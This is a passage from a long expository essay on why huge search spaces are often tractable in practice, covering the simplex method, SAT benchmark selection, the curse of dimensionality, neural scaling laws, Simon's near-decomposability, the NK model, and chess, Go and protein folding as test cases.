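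Their bound was polynomial but enormous, at about n⁸⁶ × d⁵⁵ / σ³⁰. Bach and Huiberts (2025), in *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method*, reduced it to about d^2.75 × (log n)^1.75 / √σ. For 100 variables, 1,000 limits and noise of 0.0001, ignoring constant factors, the bound falls from 10⁴⁸⁸ steps to about a billion. They did this partly by randomizing the method's route, which makes it rely less on the noise. Making the noise a hundred times smaller multiplies the new bound by ten, and they proved that no version of the simplex method can depend much less on σ.

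A billion steps is still far more than the method needs in practice, and the noise itself is unrealistic. Bach, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Smoothed Analysis*, point out that in most real linear programs more than 99.9% of the numbers are zero, whereas random noise makes all of them non-zero. If the noise affects only the non-zero numbers, Klee and Minty's example still takes exponentially many steps under one standard rule for choosing the next corner. Smoothed analysis also predicts that less precise data makes the method faster, but software manuals advise users to enter numbers as precisely as possible. In one well-known test problem, random changes of 0.1% to the numbers in one limit made the original solution violate that limit by 150% on average.

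Bach and colleagues therefore base their assumptions on how the software is built and used, which they learned from manuals, source code and interviews with developers. These assumptions include that the software tolerates small violations of a problem's limits and that users scale their input as advised. Under these assumptions, they prove that a version of the simplex method takes polynomial time. Their explanation thus depends partly on users preparing their problems to suit the solver.

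### Whether the solved problems are a fair sample

Much of the evidence for easy instances comes from problems that somebody had reason to think were solvable. People seldom publish the problems they gave up on. A firm that cannot express its planning as a satisfiability problem, or finds that no solver can handle the result, uses another method, so its problem never appears in a solver competition. Chip designers avoid circuits they could not verify, and Cook's team chose which maps to attempt.

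So the winner's 82% success rate in 2025 does not measure the share of hard problems that solvers can handle. Organisers also select against easy problems, because they want problems that separate good solvers from bad ones. CRIL's *Benchmarks selection* describes how the organisers of a related contest limited the number of easy instances. In the 2025 competition, nobody knew in advance whether 62 of the 400 formulas had solutions. The drop from 327 solved formulas in 2025 to 276 in 2026 does not mean that solvers got worse, since the formulas were different.

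Small instances that defeat solvers are better evidence, because their size can't explain the difficulty. Some come from ordinary work. MIT lecture notes mention practical formulas that take SAT solvers exponential time. Delivery routing becomes much harder with several vans that have limited space. In a popular set of 100 such problems from the library CVRPLib, 39 still lack a proven optimum, although nobody has improved on a solution in the set since June 2021. When deliveries must also meet customers' time requirements, even good solutions are hard to find. CVRPLib's *Updates* (2026) lists five improvements from 25 November 2026 alone, including one to a problem with about 167 locations. By contrast, a plain travelling-salesman tour of 383 Korean mountains took 0.88 seconds to compute on a desktop computer, according to the University of Waterloo's *More Tours of South Korea*.

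Finding a cipher key can also be written as a satisfiability problem. The formula is much smaller than many that chip makers solve routinely, but a good cipher has no structure that a solver can exploit.

Because of selection, success in practice does not show that most important problems are easy. It does show that a solver need not in effect search the whole space, since the solved instances had search spaces as vast as any. Selection can also be a way of solving the underlying problem, as when an engineer chooses a circuit that is easy to verify or a delivery firm persuades a customer to accept a wider slot. This requires the power to change the problem's terms, which a delivery firm often has and a codebreaker does not. A fairer estimate of how many problems are solvable would require a list of the problems an organisation faces, made before anyone knew which of them a solver could handle.

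## When high dimension makes a problem intractable, and when it does not

The solvers in the previous section started with a complete statement of the problem. Often a solver has only examples, such as the results of past experiments, and must work out from them how an outcome depends on many variables. It can then run out of examples long before it runs out of computing time. Richard Bellman, whose travelling-salesman method appeared in the first section, named this difficulty the curse of dimensionality.

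Suppose a chemist measures a reaction's yield at ten temperatures. If the chemist also tries ten pressures, covering every combination takes 100 measurements. With 100 variables at ten levels each, it takes 10¹⁰⁰ measurements, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

### The best possible learning rate

A chemist does not have to measure every combination, because similar settings usually give similar yields and the chemist can estimate the rest. How far apart the measurements can be depends on how smoothly the yield varies with the settings. Roughly, a function has smoothness s if one can differentiate it s times and the derivatives stay within fixed bounds. The higher s is, the more the chemist can infer from each measurement about yields at nearby settings.

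*Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression* (Stone, 1982) shows how accurately a function of d variables can be estimated from n measurements. The best method's squared error shrinks in proportion to n^(−2s/(2s+d)), and no method can beat that rate for every function of smoothness s. Cutting the squared error to a tenth therefore takes 10^(1+d/(2s)) times as much data.

| Variables | Extra data needed, s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 10 |
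|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 times | 18 times | 11 times |
| 4 | 1,000 times | 100 times | 16 times |
| 10 | 1 million times | 3,200 times | 32 times |
| 100 | 10⁵¹ times | 10²⁶ times | 1 million times |

The rate depends only on the ratio of d to s, so the error shrinks as fast for a function of 100 variables with 50 bounded derivatives as for a function of four variables with two. But the formula describes how the error shrinks once there is plenty of data. It doesn't cover how much data a learner needs before the error starts to shrink.

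### Tractability as a technical term

Information-based complexity, a branch of mathematics, studies how many times an algorithm must evaluate a function of d variables to guarantee an error of at most ε for every function in a given class. Much of the theory concerns integration, which here means finding a function's average when each variable ranges from 0 to 1. The class suffers from the curse of dimensionality if the number of evaluations grows exponentially with d. It is tractable if the number is at most C × d^q × (1/ε)^p for some constants C, p and q. It is strongly tractable if q can be zero, so that the bound does not depend on d.

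In 1959 Nikolai Bakhvalov showed that the number of function evaluations needed to integrate a function of d variables with r bounded derivatives grows like (1/ε)^(d/r) as the allowed error ε shrinks. His formula had unknown constants that could depend on d, so it did not show how the number grows when the error is fixed and variables are added. *The Curse of Dimensionality for Numerical Integration of Smooth Functions* (Hinrichs, Novak and colleagues, 2012) proved that it then grows at least as fast as d^(d/(2r+3)), which is faster than exponential. For functions with two bounded derivatives, going from 100 variables to 200 raises this minimum by a factor of about 10³⁷.

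The proof constructs a function that the algorithm's samples cannot distinguish from zero. Suppose an algorithm has evaluated a function at many points and found zero every time. The function may be zero everywhere, or it may be zero only near those points and rise smoothly to a plateau elsewhere, in which case its average is far from zero. Enough samples leave no room for the plateau in a few dimensions, but in 100 dimensions there is nearly always room, because a ball of radius 1 has a volume of only about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁰, while the cube of possible inputs has a volume of 1. Even 10³⁹ such balls, one around each sample, would cover less than a quarter of the cube.

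More smoothness does not always make a high-dimensional problem tractable. *Learning Functions of Few Arbitrary Linear Parameters in High Dimensions* (2010) describes a result by Erich Novak and Henryk Woźniakowski on approximating a whole function rather than its average. They found a class of infinitely differentiable functions of d variables for which no method can guarantee any improvement on a blind guess with fewer than 2^(d/2) samples, or about 10¹⁵ when d is 100. For integration, Hinrichs, Novak and colleagues showed in *The Curse of Dimensionality for Numerical Integration of Smooth Functions II* (2013) that infinitely differentiable functions still suffer from the curse of dimensionality if the bounds on their successive derivatives are large enough.

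The curse also applies to integrating functions that only increase and functions that curve only one way. *Digital inversive vectors can achieve strong polynomial tractability* (2015) traces this to the fact that, in the standard function classes, every variable and every group of variables can matter as much as any other. But *Polynomial tractability for integration in an unweighted function space* (2022) points to classes that are tractable even though all their variables play the same role.

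### Averaging by random sampling

A pollster who wants to know the average income in a country can interview 1,000 random people, and the result is about as accurate for a hundred million inhabitants as for one million. The Monte Carlo method uses random sampling in the same way to estimate the average value of a function. The typical error after n samples is σ/√n, a formula that doesn't include the number of variables. Here σ is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the function's values are spread.

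Owen (2026), in *Randomized quasi-Monte Carlo integration*, explains why this is compatible with Bakhvalov's theorem. In the theorem, an adversary chooses the function after seeing where the algorithm will sample. With random sampling, the function is fixed before the points are drawn, so the adversary cannot put a plateau where the points are sure to miss it.

Random sampling is slow, since each further decimal place of accuracy takes 100 times as many samples, and it can only estimate averages. A thousand random reactions are enough to estimate the average yield over all settings of 100 controls, but they are unlikely to include one close to the best setting, and they may be little help in predicting the yield at a particular setting.

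### Variables that matter less and less

In 1998 Ian Sloan and Henryk Woźniakowski proposed giving each variable a weight that limits how strongly a function may depend on it. A group of variables gets the product of its members' weights, so the tightest limits fall on effects that many variables produce together. Integration is strongly tractable if the sum of the weights stays below a fixed limit however many variables there are. The weights 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on meet this condition because their sum never exceeds 1.65, whereas the sum of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on grows without limit.

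Owen considers such assumptions very optimistic. Suppose the limits for weights of 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on are scaled so that no function satisfying them has a variance (σ²) above 1. Interactions among three or more variables then contribute less than 0.01 to the variance of any such function. A function outside the limits can still have a guarantee, but a weaker one. For the product of ten variables, each measured from its midpoint, the guaranteed error is 3.6 million times as large as for a function that just satisfies the original limits.

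### Mortgages in 360 dimensions

A collateralized mortgage obligation divides the payments from a pool of mortgages among several classes of investors, called tranches. Each tranche's value depends on future interest rates, partly because borrowers tend to repay early when rates fall. Thirty-year mortgages involve 360 monthly rates, and the value is an average over all the paths those rates could take. A grid with only two possible rates per month would have about 2 × 10¹⁰⁸ points.

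The usual way to compute such averages was random sampling. Quasi-Monte Carlo instead uses points that a formula spreads out evenly, which avoids the clumps and gaps of random points. Many specialists thought this helped only up to about 20 dimensions. Paskov and Traub (1995), in *Faster Valuation of Financial Derivatives*, tested it on ten tranches with up to 360 dimensions, and one type of evenly spread points beat random sampling every time. Papageorgiou (1996), in *New Results on Deterministic Pricing of Financial Derivatives*, reported that another type valued the hardest tranche to within 1% with 170 points, compared with 2,700 random ones.

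In *Valuation of mortgage-backed securities using Brownian bridges to reduce effective dimension*, Caflisch, Morokoff and Owen attributed such results to low effective dimension, meaning that few variables or combinations of variables matter to the answer. For one mortgage function, they inferred that about 99.96% of the variance came from the separate effects of individual months rather than from interactions between months. When effects add up in this way, ten well-chosen paths are enough to try ten levels of every month's rate, because all 360 rates can change from one path to the next.

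A problem's effective dimension depends on which definition is used. *Effective dimension of some weighted pre-Sobolev spaces with dominating mixed partial derivatives* (Owen, 2017) gives two. In the superposition sense, it is the smallest k for which effects involving at most k variables at a time account for 99% of the variance. In the truncation sense, it is the smallest k for which the first k variables account for 99%. The mortgage function has an effective dimension of 1 in the superposition sense. Spassimir Paskov, using a definition close to truncation, got values between 42 and 338 for the ten tranches. So the later months mattered, but a solver could treat them separately.

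The idea of effective dimension dates to 1951, when Robert Richtmyer at Los Alamos noticed that his calculations of neutron chain reactions had more than 20 nominal dimensions but only four or five effective ones. Evenly spread points still gave him little advantage, and Owen thinks Richtmyer's functions were not smooth enough. Low effective dimension is therefore not always enough for such points to help.

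It is also hard to recognise in advance. Owen notes that users usually explain a success afterwards, because a function's formula may not show which interactions are important. He tested five engineering formulas with six to ten inputs, using about 10,000 evaluations for each. Evenly spread points with some randomness reduced the variance of the estimate by a factor of 3.4 for a robot arm and two million for an electronic circuit, although the two formulas have similar numbers of inputs. One likely reason is that the position of the robot's hand depends on several joint angles together.

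### Barron's kind of smoothness

In 1993 the statistician Andrew Barron identified a kind of smoothness that removes d from the exponent for neural networks. Mathematicians can write many functions as sums of waves of different frequencies. Barron multiplied the size of each wave by its frequency, added up the results, and called the total C. He proved that a network with a single layer of m units can approximate the function with a squared error of at most about C²/m. Using ten times as many units therefore cuts the bound to a tenth, whatever the number of variables.

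This is because a function with a finite C is a kind of weighted average of simple units, and a random sample of m units closely approximates that average, much as an opinion poll approximates the views of a whole population. *Sparse-Aware Neural Networks for Nonlinear Functionals* (2026) describes recent work that extends the approach to problems in which each input is itself a function, such as a temperature curve.

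However, C can grow exponentially with the number of variables, in which case the curse of dimensionality remains in the constant even though it is gone from the exponent. Barron's approximation theorem also shows only that a good network exists, not how to find it.

### Functions built from small parts

Many functions with a large number of inputs can be computed in steps that each use only a few. To multiply 100 numbers, for example, a computer can multiply them in pairs, then multiply the results in pairs, and so on, which takes 99 multiplications of two numbers each. Tomaso Poggio of MIT and co-workers call such functions compositionally sparse. Their definition requires the number of steps to grow at most polynomially with the number of inputs, and each step to use no more than a small, fixed number of inputs.

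A network whose layers match this structure can learn each small part instead of one large function. According to *Position* (Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2025), approximating such a function of d variables to within an error of ε takes on the order of (1/ε)^d parameters in a single-layer network, but d × (1/ε)² in a matching deep network. With 100 variables and an error of 0.1, the single-layer network needs roughly 10¹⁰⁰ parameters and the deep network roughly 10,000.

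Similar savings apply to data. *New Approximation Results and Optimal Estimation for Fully Connected Deep Neural Networks* (2025) shows that how fast the error falls with more data depends on the number of inputs to the largest part instead of the total number of variables. If every part has two bounded derivatives and at most four inputs, cutting the squared error to a tenth takes roughly 100 times as much data, as in the s = 2 column above, even if the whole function has 100 variables.

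In *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation*, Poggio (2025) argues that this structure is extremely common, because every function that a computer can calculate in polynomial time has it. A computer changes only a few bits at each step, based on a few others. All the steps together form a circuit with a polynomial number of gates, each with at most three inputs, and a small part of a neural network can imitate each gate.

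The theorem is correct, but it covers only functions that can be computed efficiently, and it does not show that the functions people care about are among them. For instance, nobody knows a polynomial-time method for finding the shortest tour of a list of cities. Building a function from small parts does not guarantee small errors either. If each layer can double the errors it receives, an error in the first of 30 layers can grow about 500 million-fold by the last.

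A function can also be easy to compute but infeasible to learn. Anyone with the key can compute a cipher quickly, so the cipher is compositionally sparse, yet an attacker who sees many messages and their encrypted versions should not be able to learn it. Danhofer and colleagues cite a 1986 theorem by Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali about one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. If such functions exist, no efficient algorithm can learn every small circuit from examples of its inputs and outputs.

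Learning is much easier with examples of the intermediate steps. Danhofer and colleagues show that any efficiently computable function can be learned if there is a separate set of examples for each of its small parts. They suggest this is one reason language models benefit from writing out their reasoning step by step. The result also suggests that AI will learn skills more easily when people have written down the intermediate steps, as in mathematics and programming, than when only the final outcomes are on record.

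### Data near a low-dimensional surface

A million-pixel photograph is a point in a million-dimensional space. If a fixed camera photographs the same clock under constant light, only the time changes, so all the photographs lie along a single curve. Varying the brightness as well spreads them over a two-dimensional surface, and turning the camera adds a third dimension. The number of directions in which the data vary is called their intrinsic dimension. A learner that only has to handle points on or near the surface can learn from samples that cover it, without filling the million-dimensional space around it.

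In 2020 Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan used this idea to explain neural scaling laws, which describe how a network's error falls regularly as the network grows. A network with N adjustable numbers can divide a d-dimensional surface into roughly N patches, each with a width proportional to N^(−1/d). If the network fits a flat piece to each patch, the error from curvature is proportional to the square of the width, so the squared error is proportional to the fourth power of the width. The squared error then falls as N^(−4/d), so the scaling exponent is about 4/d.

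Researchers got quite different values for language models depending on how they measured them. In 2020, Kaplan and others at OpenAI found an exponent of about 0.076, which implies about 53 dimensions. In 2022, a DeepMind team that gave its larger models more data found an exponent of about 0.34 for the part of the error that training can remove, which implies about 12. *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) considers the later exponent more informative because the earlier models had too little training. That paper's formula has a 2 in place of the 4, which halves both dimensions, and it describes such figures as order-of-magnitude estimates. *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* (2026), however, says the larger exponent applies only to relatively small datasets.

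Particle physics offers a cleaner test, because the laws of physics fix the number of independent variables in a collision. *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates* (2026) finds that when networks learn to approximate the formulas for such collisions, their errors fall at least as fast as the intrinsic dimension predicts. The dimension seems to set a lower limit on the scaling exponent, which networks can exceed.

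*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) explains the exponents without any surface, using two properties of text. One is how quickly the correlation between two tokens (words or parts of words) fades as the distance between them grows. The other is how much easier the next token becomes to predict as a model sees more of the preceding text. The paper's formula has no adjustable constants, and it closely matched how error fell with more data for language models trained on two collections of text.

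*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) proposes that the exponents hardly depend on the data: general features of how networks learn fix an exponent of about 1/3, and the data affect only the constant in front. If so, researchers could not infer the dimension of language from an exponent. Estimates of dimension can also mislead. *Symmetry without a manifold* (2026) finds that standard methods return a plausible intrinsic dimension for addition on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2, even though the data do not lie on a smooth surface and have no intrinsic dimension.

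Scaling exponents do not yet establish how many dimensions language has, but they do rule out the pessimistic case, in which a text of 1,000 words behaves like 1,000 independent variables. The 4/d formula would then give an exponent of 0.004, and cutting the error to a tenth would take a network 10²⁵⁰ times as large. With an exponent of 0.076, the network would have to be 10¹³ times as large, which is still out of reach. With an exponent of 0.34, it would have to be about 900 times as large.

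### Local interactions and symmetry

In a 2017 paper, the physicists Henry Lin and Max Tegmark and the mathematician David Rolnick argued that learning works because the laws of physics are unusually simple. The laws involve only a few variables at a time, objects mostly affect their immediate surroundings, and the same laws apply everywhere.

Each of these properties greatly reduces how much a learner has to find out. Consider a square picture with about 1,000 black or white pixels, and a rule that gives every picture a score. If the rule is unrestricted, a table of the scores needs about 10³⁰¹ entries. If pixels affect the score only in pairs, about 500,000 numbers describe all the interactions. If only adjacent pixels interact, about 2,000 numbers are enough. If the interaction is also the same all over the picture, two numbers are enough, one for horizontal neighbours and one for vertical.

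Symmetry also reduces the amount of data needed, because a single observation can provide many examples of the same law. Each day's weather map shows the same physics in thousands of places. That may be one reason GraphCast could learn from four decades of records, although by an old estimate, forecasting from similar past weather would require 10³⁰ years of records.

Locality limits how many numbers it takes to describe a system, but questions about the system can still be hard to answer, even when its laws are simple. In some disordered magnets, each atom interacts only with its neighbours, but some pairs favour pointing the same way and others favour opposite ways. Finding the arrangement with the lowest energy is NP-hard in three dimensions. Computers that run ciphers also obey local physical laws, yet the ciphers can be hard to break.

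### Simon's watchmakers

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon gave a different reason to expect structure, based on how complex things form. He imagined two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Customers often phone, and an unfinished assembly falls apart when its maker puts it down to answer. Tempus builds each watch in one go. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch.

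Suppose there is a 1% chance of an interruption each time Tempus or Hora adds a part. Tempus gets through 1,000 additions without interruption in only about 43 of every million attempts, so he needs about 2.3 million additions on average to finish one watch. Hora has 111 units to assemble, but he completes each on the first attempt nine times out of ten, so he needs fewer than 1,200 additions per watch on average. Simon's rough estimate was that Tempus would take 4,000 times as long as Hora, but an exact calculation gives about 2,000.

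The difference grows rapidly with the number of parts. If a watch had 2,000 parts, Hora's work would roughly double, while Tempus's would increase 23,000-fold. Simon concluded that complex things made of stable sub-units should predominate in nature because they are the ones that have time to evolve.

Simon applied the same reasoning to solving problems. A safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings, has 10²⁰ combinations, and a burglar would have to try half of them on average. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar can find the settings one at a time, in about 500 tries altogether. Signs of partial progress help a problem-solver in the same way that stable units help Hora. Cipher designers take care that a partly correct key gives no such signs.

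Simon called a system nearly decomposable if its parts interact strongly within groups and only weakly between them. His example is an insulated building whose rooms have thick walls and contain cubicles with thin partitions. Within hours, the cubicles in each room reach the same temperature, almost regardless of the other rooms, so one can study each room separately over that period. Over the following days, the temperatures of the rooms slowly even out, and one thermometer per room is enough to follow the process because only each room's average temperature matters.

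Simon thought that most things are only weakly connected with most other things, and that a tolerable description of the world can leave out nearly all possible interactions. He also gave exceptions, such as consumer spending, which connects strongly with most industries in an economy even though prices in one industry depend mainly on a few other industries. He conceded that important systems without this pattern of weak connections might exist and "to a considerable extent escape our observation and our understanding". The previous section describes the same selection problem for solved instances.

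Simon's argument is strongest for things assembled step by step, such as organisms, companies and software. It may also apply to proteins, since evolution has kept the ones that fold reliably, and AlphaFold learns largely from those. It gives no reason to expect the same structure in problems that didn't arise from step-by-step assembly, such as finding the lowest-energy arrangement of a disordered magnet.

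### The NK model

Researchers can use the biologist Stuart Kauffman's NK model to test how interaction between parts affects search. A system has N parts, each in one of two states. Each part contributes a score between 0 and 1 that depends on its own state and the states of K other parts. For each part, the model draws a separate random score for every combination of those K + 1 states. The system's fitness is the average of the N scores. Someone looking for high fitness can start anywhere, change one part at a time and keep only the changes that raise it.

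With K = 0, each part has a better state whatever states the others are in. The landscape has a single peak, and the hiker reaches it in at most N changes, even though there are 2ᴺ combinations. With K at its maximum of N − 1, changing any part redraws every score, so the scores of neighbouring combinations are unrelated. The average number of peaks is 2ᴺ/(N + 1). For 20 parts, that is about 50,000 peaks among about a million combinations, and the hiker usually gets stuck on one after a few steps.

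In larger systems, a search that gets stuck also falls further short of the best combination. With 100 parts that all interact, a random combination has a fitness of about 0.50, the average peak about 0.57, and the best combination roughly 0.81. Nearby scores give no clue to where the best combination is, whatever the search method, because the scores are unrelated.

In between, difficulty depends on the pattern of interaction as well as the amount. Suppose the parts form a line and each depends on the next four. The landscape has many peaks, so the hiker gets stuck on a lower one, but a program can work along the line, keeping the best result for each combination of the last four states. For 100 parts this takes about 3,200 comparisons instead of 2¹⁰⁰, and the program always finds the best combination. If each part can instead depend on any two others, finding the best combination is NP-hard.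 Similarly, checking whether a logical formula can be satisfied is NP-hard in general but tractable when the formula has low treewidth, meaning that the connections between its variables are close to a tree.

The model thus supports Simon's view that sparse, local interaction makes large problems manageable, but it does not show how much interaction real systems have. The model's problems are also harder than most real ones in one respect, because any change to a part's inputs gives that part a completely unrelated score. In baking, for example, raising the oven temperature by one degree rarely changes the cake much.

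### What remains hard

Some functions depend on all their variables at once. One example is a lamp with 100 switches that is on whenever an odd number of them are up. Flipping any switch changes the result, and knowing the positions of 99 gives no information about whether the lamp is on. The effective dimension is 100 in both of Owen's senses, yet a computer can work out the answer in 99 small steps. If an unknown half of the switches do nothing, a learner can usually identify the ones that matter using school algebra and perfect records of a little over 100 random trials. If some of the records are wrong, the algebra fails, and cryptographers have proposed ciphers that rely on this noisy version being infeasible to solve. A small amount of noise can therefore make an easy problem with strong interactions very hard.

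Even averages can suffer from the curse of dimensionality when they depend on rare events. Suppose an accident happens only if 20 independent safeguards all fail, each with a probability of one half. The chance is about one in a million, and estimating it to within 10% by random sampling takes about 100 million samples. With 40 safeguards it takes about 10¹⁴. The error still shrinks as σ/√n, but it has to be small compared with the probability itself, which halves with each additional safeguard. Engineers can reduce the number of samples needed by simulating failures more often than they would really occur and correcting for this afterwards. But they need to know which combinations of failures are dangerous, and in a system with many interacting parts that may be the hardest thing to find out.

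Every method that relies on structure has trouble with cases unlike its data. A network that has learned the curve of clock photographs has no examples of a clock with a missing hand. Many functions agree along the curve but differ away from it, so more photographs of the intact clock cannot be used to determine which is right. Similarly, a mortgage valuation whose only uncertain inputs are 360 monthly interest rates can average over those rates very precisely and still be badly wrong if house prices fall and borrowers across the country stop paying, as happened in the United States from 2007.

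## Chess, Go, protein folding and chemistry as tests

Chess, Go, protein folding and chemistry all have search spaces far too large to search exhaustively. In each case, people have cited this size to argue that computers could not do certain things, and enough time has passed to compare those arguments with what happened.

### Chess

*Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) assumes about 30 legal moves in a typical position. One move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and 40 moves by each side give 10¹²⁰ possible games. A machine that examined one game every microsecond would need about 10¹⁰⁶ years to choose its first move. A dictionary listing the right move for every position would need about 10⁴³ entries.

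Shannon concluded only that a machine could not play perfect chess by these methods. He thought it could still play well, and he criticised Edgar Allan Poe for confusing the two. Poe had argued that a famous chess automaton must contain a hidden person because it sometimes lost, and a true machine would always win. He was right about the person, but his reasoning was wrong, because it is much easier to build a machine that wins occasionally than one that always wins.

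Shannon's machine would look a few moves ahead and score the resulting positions by rules of thumb, such as nine points for a queen, five for a rook and one for a pawn. It would work backwards from those scores on the assumption that the opponent always picks the reply worst for the machine. Scores are unreliable in the middle of an exchange, since a player who has just captured a queen may be about to lose one, so the machine would follow each exchange until the position settled before scoring it.

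Later programs also skipped moves that could not affect the result. Once a program has found a safe move for White, it can reject another move as soon as it finds one reply that wins White's queen. With 35 options at each turn, looking eight turns ahead means examining 2.3 trillion positions. If the program considers the best moves first, this shortcut reduces the number to about three million and gives the same answer. Deep Blue combined such methods with a speed of 200 million positions a second to beat Kasparov in 1997.

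Complete tables of perfect play exist for chess endings with seven or fewer pieces, but not for the 32-piece starting position.

### Go

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a 19 by 19 grid and try to surround territory. Two months after Deep Blue's victory, The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997) explained why Go would be harder for computers than chess. A player has about 200 legal moves at a typical turn. Even after discarding hopeless lines, a computer as fast as Deep Blue would need a year and a half to look 14 moves ahead. The astrophysicist Piet Hut told the newspaper it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat humans at Go, "maybe even longer".

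The article also gave a reason unrelated to the number of moves. Counting pieces gives a rough idea of who is winning at chess, but nobody could write a comparable rule for Go, where a single stone can doom a large group that was safe. David Fotland, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs, called brute-force search worthless for the game. His program typically considered only five or ten moves per turn, chosen with the help of about 1,100 patterns. This approach was broadly right, but programmers could not write down enough of what experts see.

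AlphaGo learned it instead. In October 2015, 18 years after Hut's forecast, it beat the European champion Fan Hui by five games to nil. The president of the British Go Association said in Smithsonian magazine's *Google's New AI Can Beat Human Champions at the Game of Go* that he had still expected to wait another five to ten years.

Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, estimate that a Go player has about 250 possible moves per turn and that a game lasts about 150 turns, which gives some 10³⁶⁰ possible sequences of moves. AlphaGo used two neural networks so that it had to search only a tiny fraction of them. A policy network, which first learned from 30 million positions in games between strong players, suggested a few promising moves. A value network estimated who would win from a given position, so the program did not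 have to play each line to the end.

The program explored one line of play at a time. It favoured moves that the policy network recommended, that had turned out well so far, or that it had seldom tried. After scoring the position at the end of a line, it updated its estimates for the moves leading there. Finally, it played the move it had explored most often.

AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions against Fan Hui than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. It saved much less computation than this suggests, because running the networks takes far more work than adding up piece values. Training also needed a great deal of data. When the researchers trained the value network on complete human games, it memorised the results. They solved this by using 30 million positions, each from a separate game that the program played against itself.

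AlphaZero, its successor, learned from the rules and self-play, without human games. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) report in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that it examined 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, then a champion chess program. AlphaZero won 28 of its 100 games against Stockfish and drew the rest. Critics objected that Stockfish had too little memory in that match, but AlphaZero also won a later match of 1,000 games.

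Superhuman Go programs can still lose to simple tricks. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained opponents specifically to beat KataGo, the strongest freely available program. The most reliable trick is to get KataGo to form a ring of stones and then surround the ring. Human players can easily see the danger, and an expert can copy the attack.

KataGo's developer added such positions to its training, but a retrained attacker still won 56% of games, even when KataGo explored 65,536 lines per move. The researchers then ran nine rounds of training in which the attacker and defender took turns improving. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computation, won 81% of games when the defender explored 512 lines per move. Changing the type of neural network did not remove the weakness. A learned evaluation that is excellent in ordinary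 games can still be badly wrong in positions unlike its training data, and an opponent can seek out those positions.

### Guinn's chess experiment

In *Limits of the Technological Singularity*, Guinn used chess to measure how much a solver gains from searching further. Stockfish played the first 20 moves of 100 games against itself. It then chose a move in each of the 100 resulting positions at a series of search budgets, each twice the one before. Guinn compared these choices with the three best moves from a search of 2³⁴ positions (about 17 billion), which took roughly four hours.

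Disagreement with this standard fell steeply at first and then levelled off. Stockfish was as likely to choose one of the top moves after examining 2²³ positions as after 2³⁰, which is 128 times as many. Beyond about half a million positions, each doubling changed its move about 5% of the time.

Guinn preferred this measure to ratings, which depend on the percentage of games won. If one player wins every game, that percentage doesn't show how much better the player is. But agreement with the best move does not measure playing strength. In one position several moves may be equally good, so choosing a different one makes no difference, while in another a single move decides the game.

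The two measures can diverge widely in neural networks. AlphaGo became much stronger when its policy network got slightly better at predicting experts' moves. But *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) reports that a chess network trained only on puzzles improved the most at solving them but lost about 260 Elo points in playing strength.

A 5% chance of playing a different move also adds up over a whole game. A player who makes 40 moves will play at least one different move in 87% of games. The historical trend in chess ratings implies a score of about 60% for each doubling of computing power, close to Guinn's estimate for a 5% edge. If that trend held for ten doublings, the score would be about 98%, though frequent draws between top programs make so large a margin unlikely.

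The experiment also used only 100 positions. With a sample that small, a measured rate of 5% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 11%, so the results cannot establish that the rate stays constant. Guinn's standard was a longer search by the same program, so the flattening curve shows that Stockfish's shorter searches converge on the moves its longer search picks. A program that evaluates positions better, as AlphaZero did, may choose other moves.

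### Chess without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a network could play chess without looking ahead. They took positions from ten million human games and had the chess engine Stockfish score every legal move, about 15 billion in all. The scoring would have taken a single processor 24 years. Their network learned to predict these scores and played the move with the highest predicted score. It could not rely on memory, because nearly every game soon reaches positions that were not in its training data.

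The network was rated 2895 in fast online games against people. In a tournament against other programs it was rated 2299, while Stockfish with a twentieth of a second per legal move reached 2711. The network was also poor at finishing games it was winning, because it gave many moves the top score and drifted between plans. The researchers let Stockfish choose the move in such cases. Miłosz and co-workers avoid calling such networks "grandmasters", since online ratings run high and nobody has tested the networks in slow games.

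One network's shortfall is weak evidence that no compact evaluation can replace search in chess. The essay *The Structure of Opacity* (2025) treats the remaining gap as such evidence, though it acknowledges that nobody can prove the claim. The gap soon narrowed when Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, built a network around the geometry of the board. It reached 2466 on a scale that gives the 2024 network 2299, with about a third of the computation per move.

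Search is still useful even when a program's judgement improves, at least for the strongest programs. In the 2024 tournament, the program Leela Chess Zero was rated 2418 when it relied on its value network alone and 2858 when it explored 400 lines per move. Installing the new network in Leela added more than 100 points to its strength with search.

### Protein folding

A protein is a chain of amino acids that usually folds into a particular shape, and its function depends on that shape. In 1969 the molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal estimated that a chain of 150 amino acids could take about 10³⁰⁰ shapes. Trying them at random would take far longer than the age of the universe, yet many proteins fold in seconds or less. Levinthal inferred that proteins do not fold by trying shapes at random.

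One reason proteins can fold quickly is that a chain's energy falls as more of it takes the correct arrangement. Robert Zwanzig, Attila Szabo and Biman Bagchi calculated in 1992 that a small energy penalty for each locally wrong arrangement is enough to reduce folding to a realistic time. The penalties work like the clicks of Simon's safe, which let a burglar set one dial at a time.

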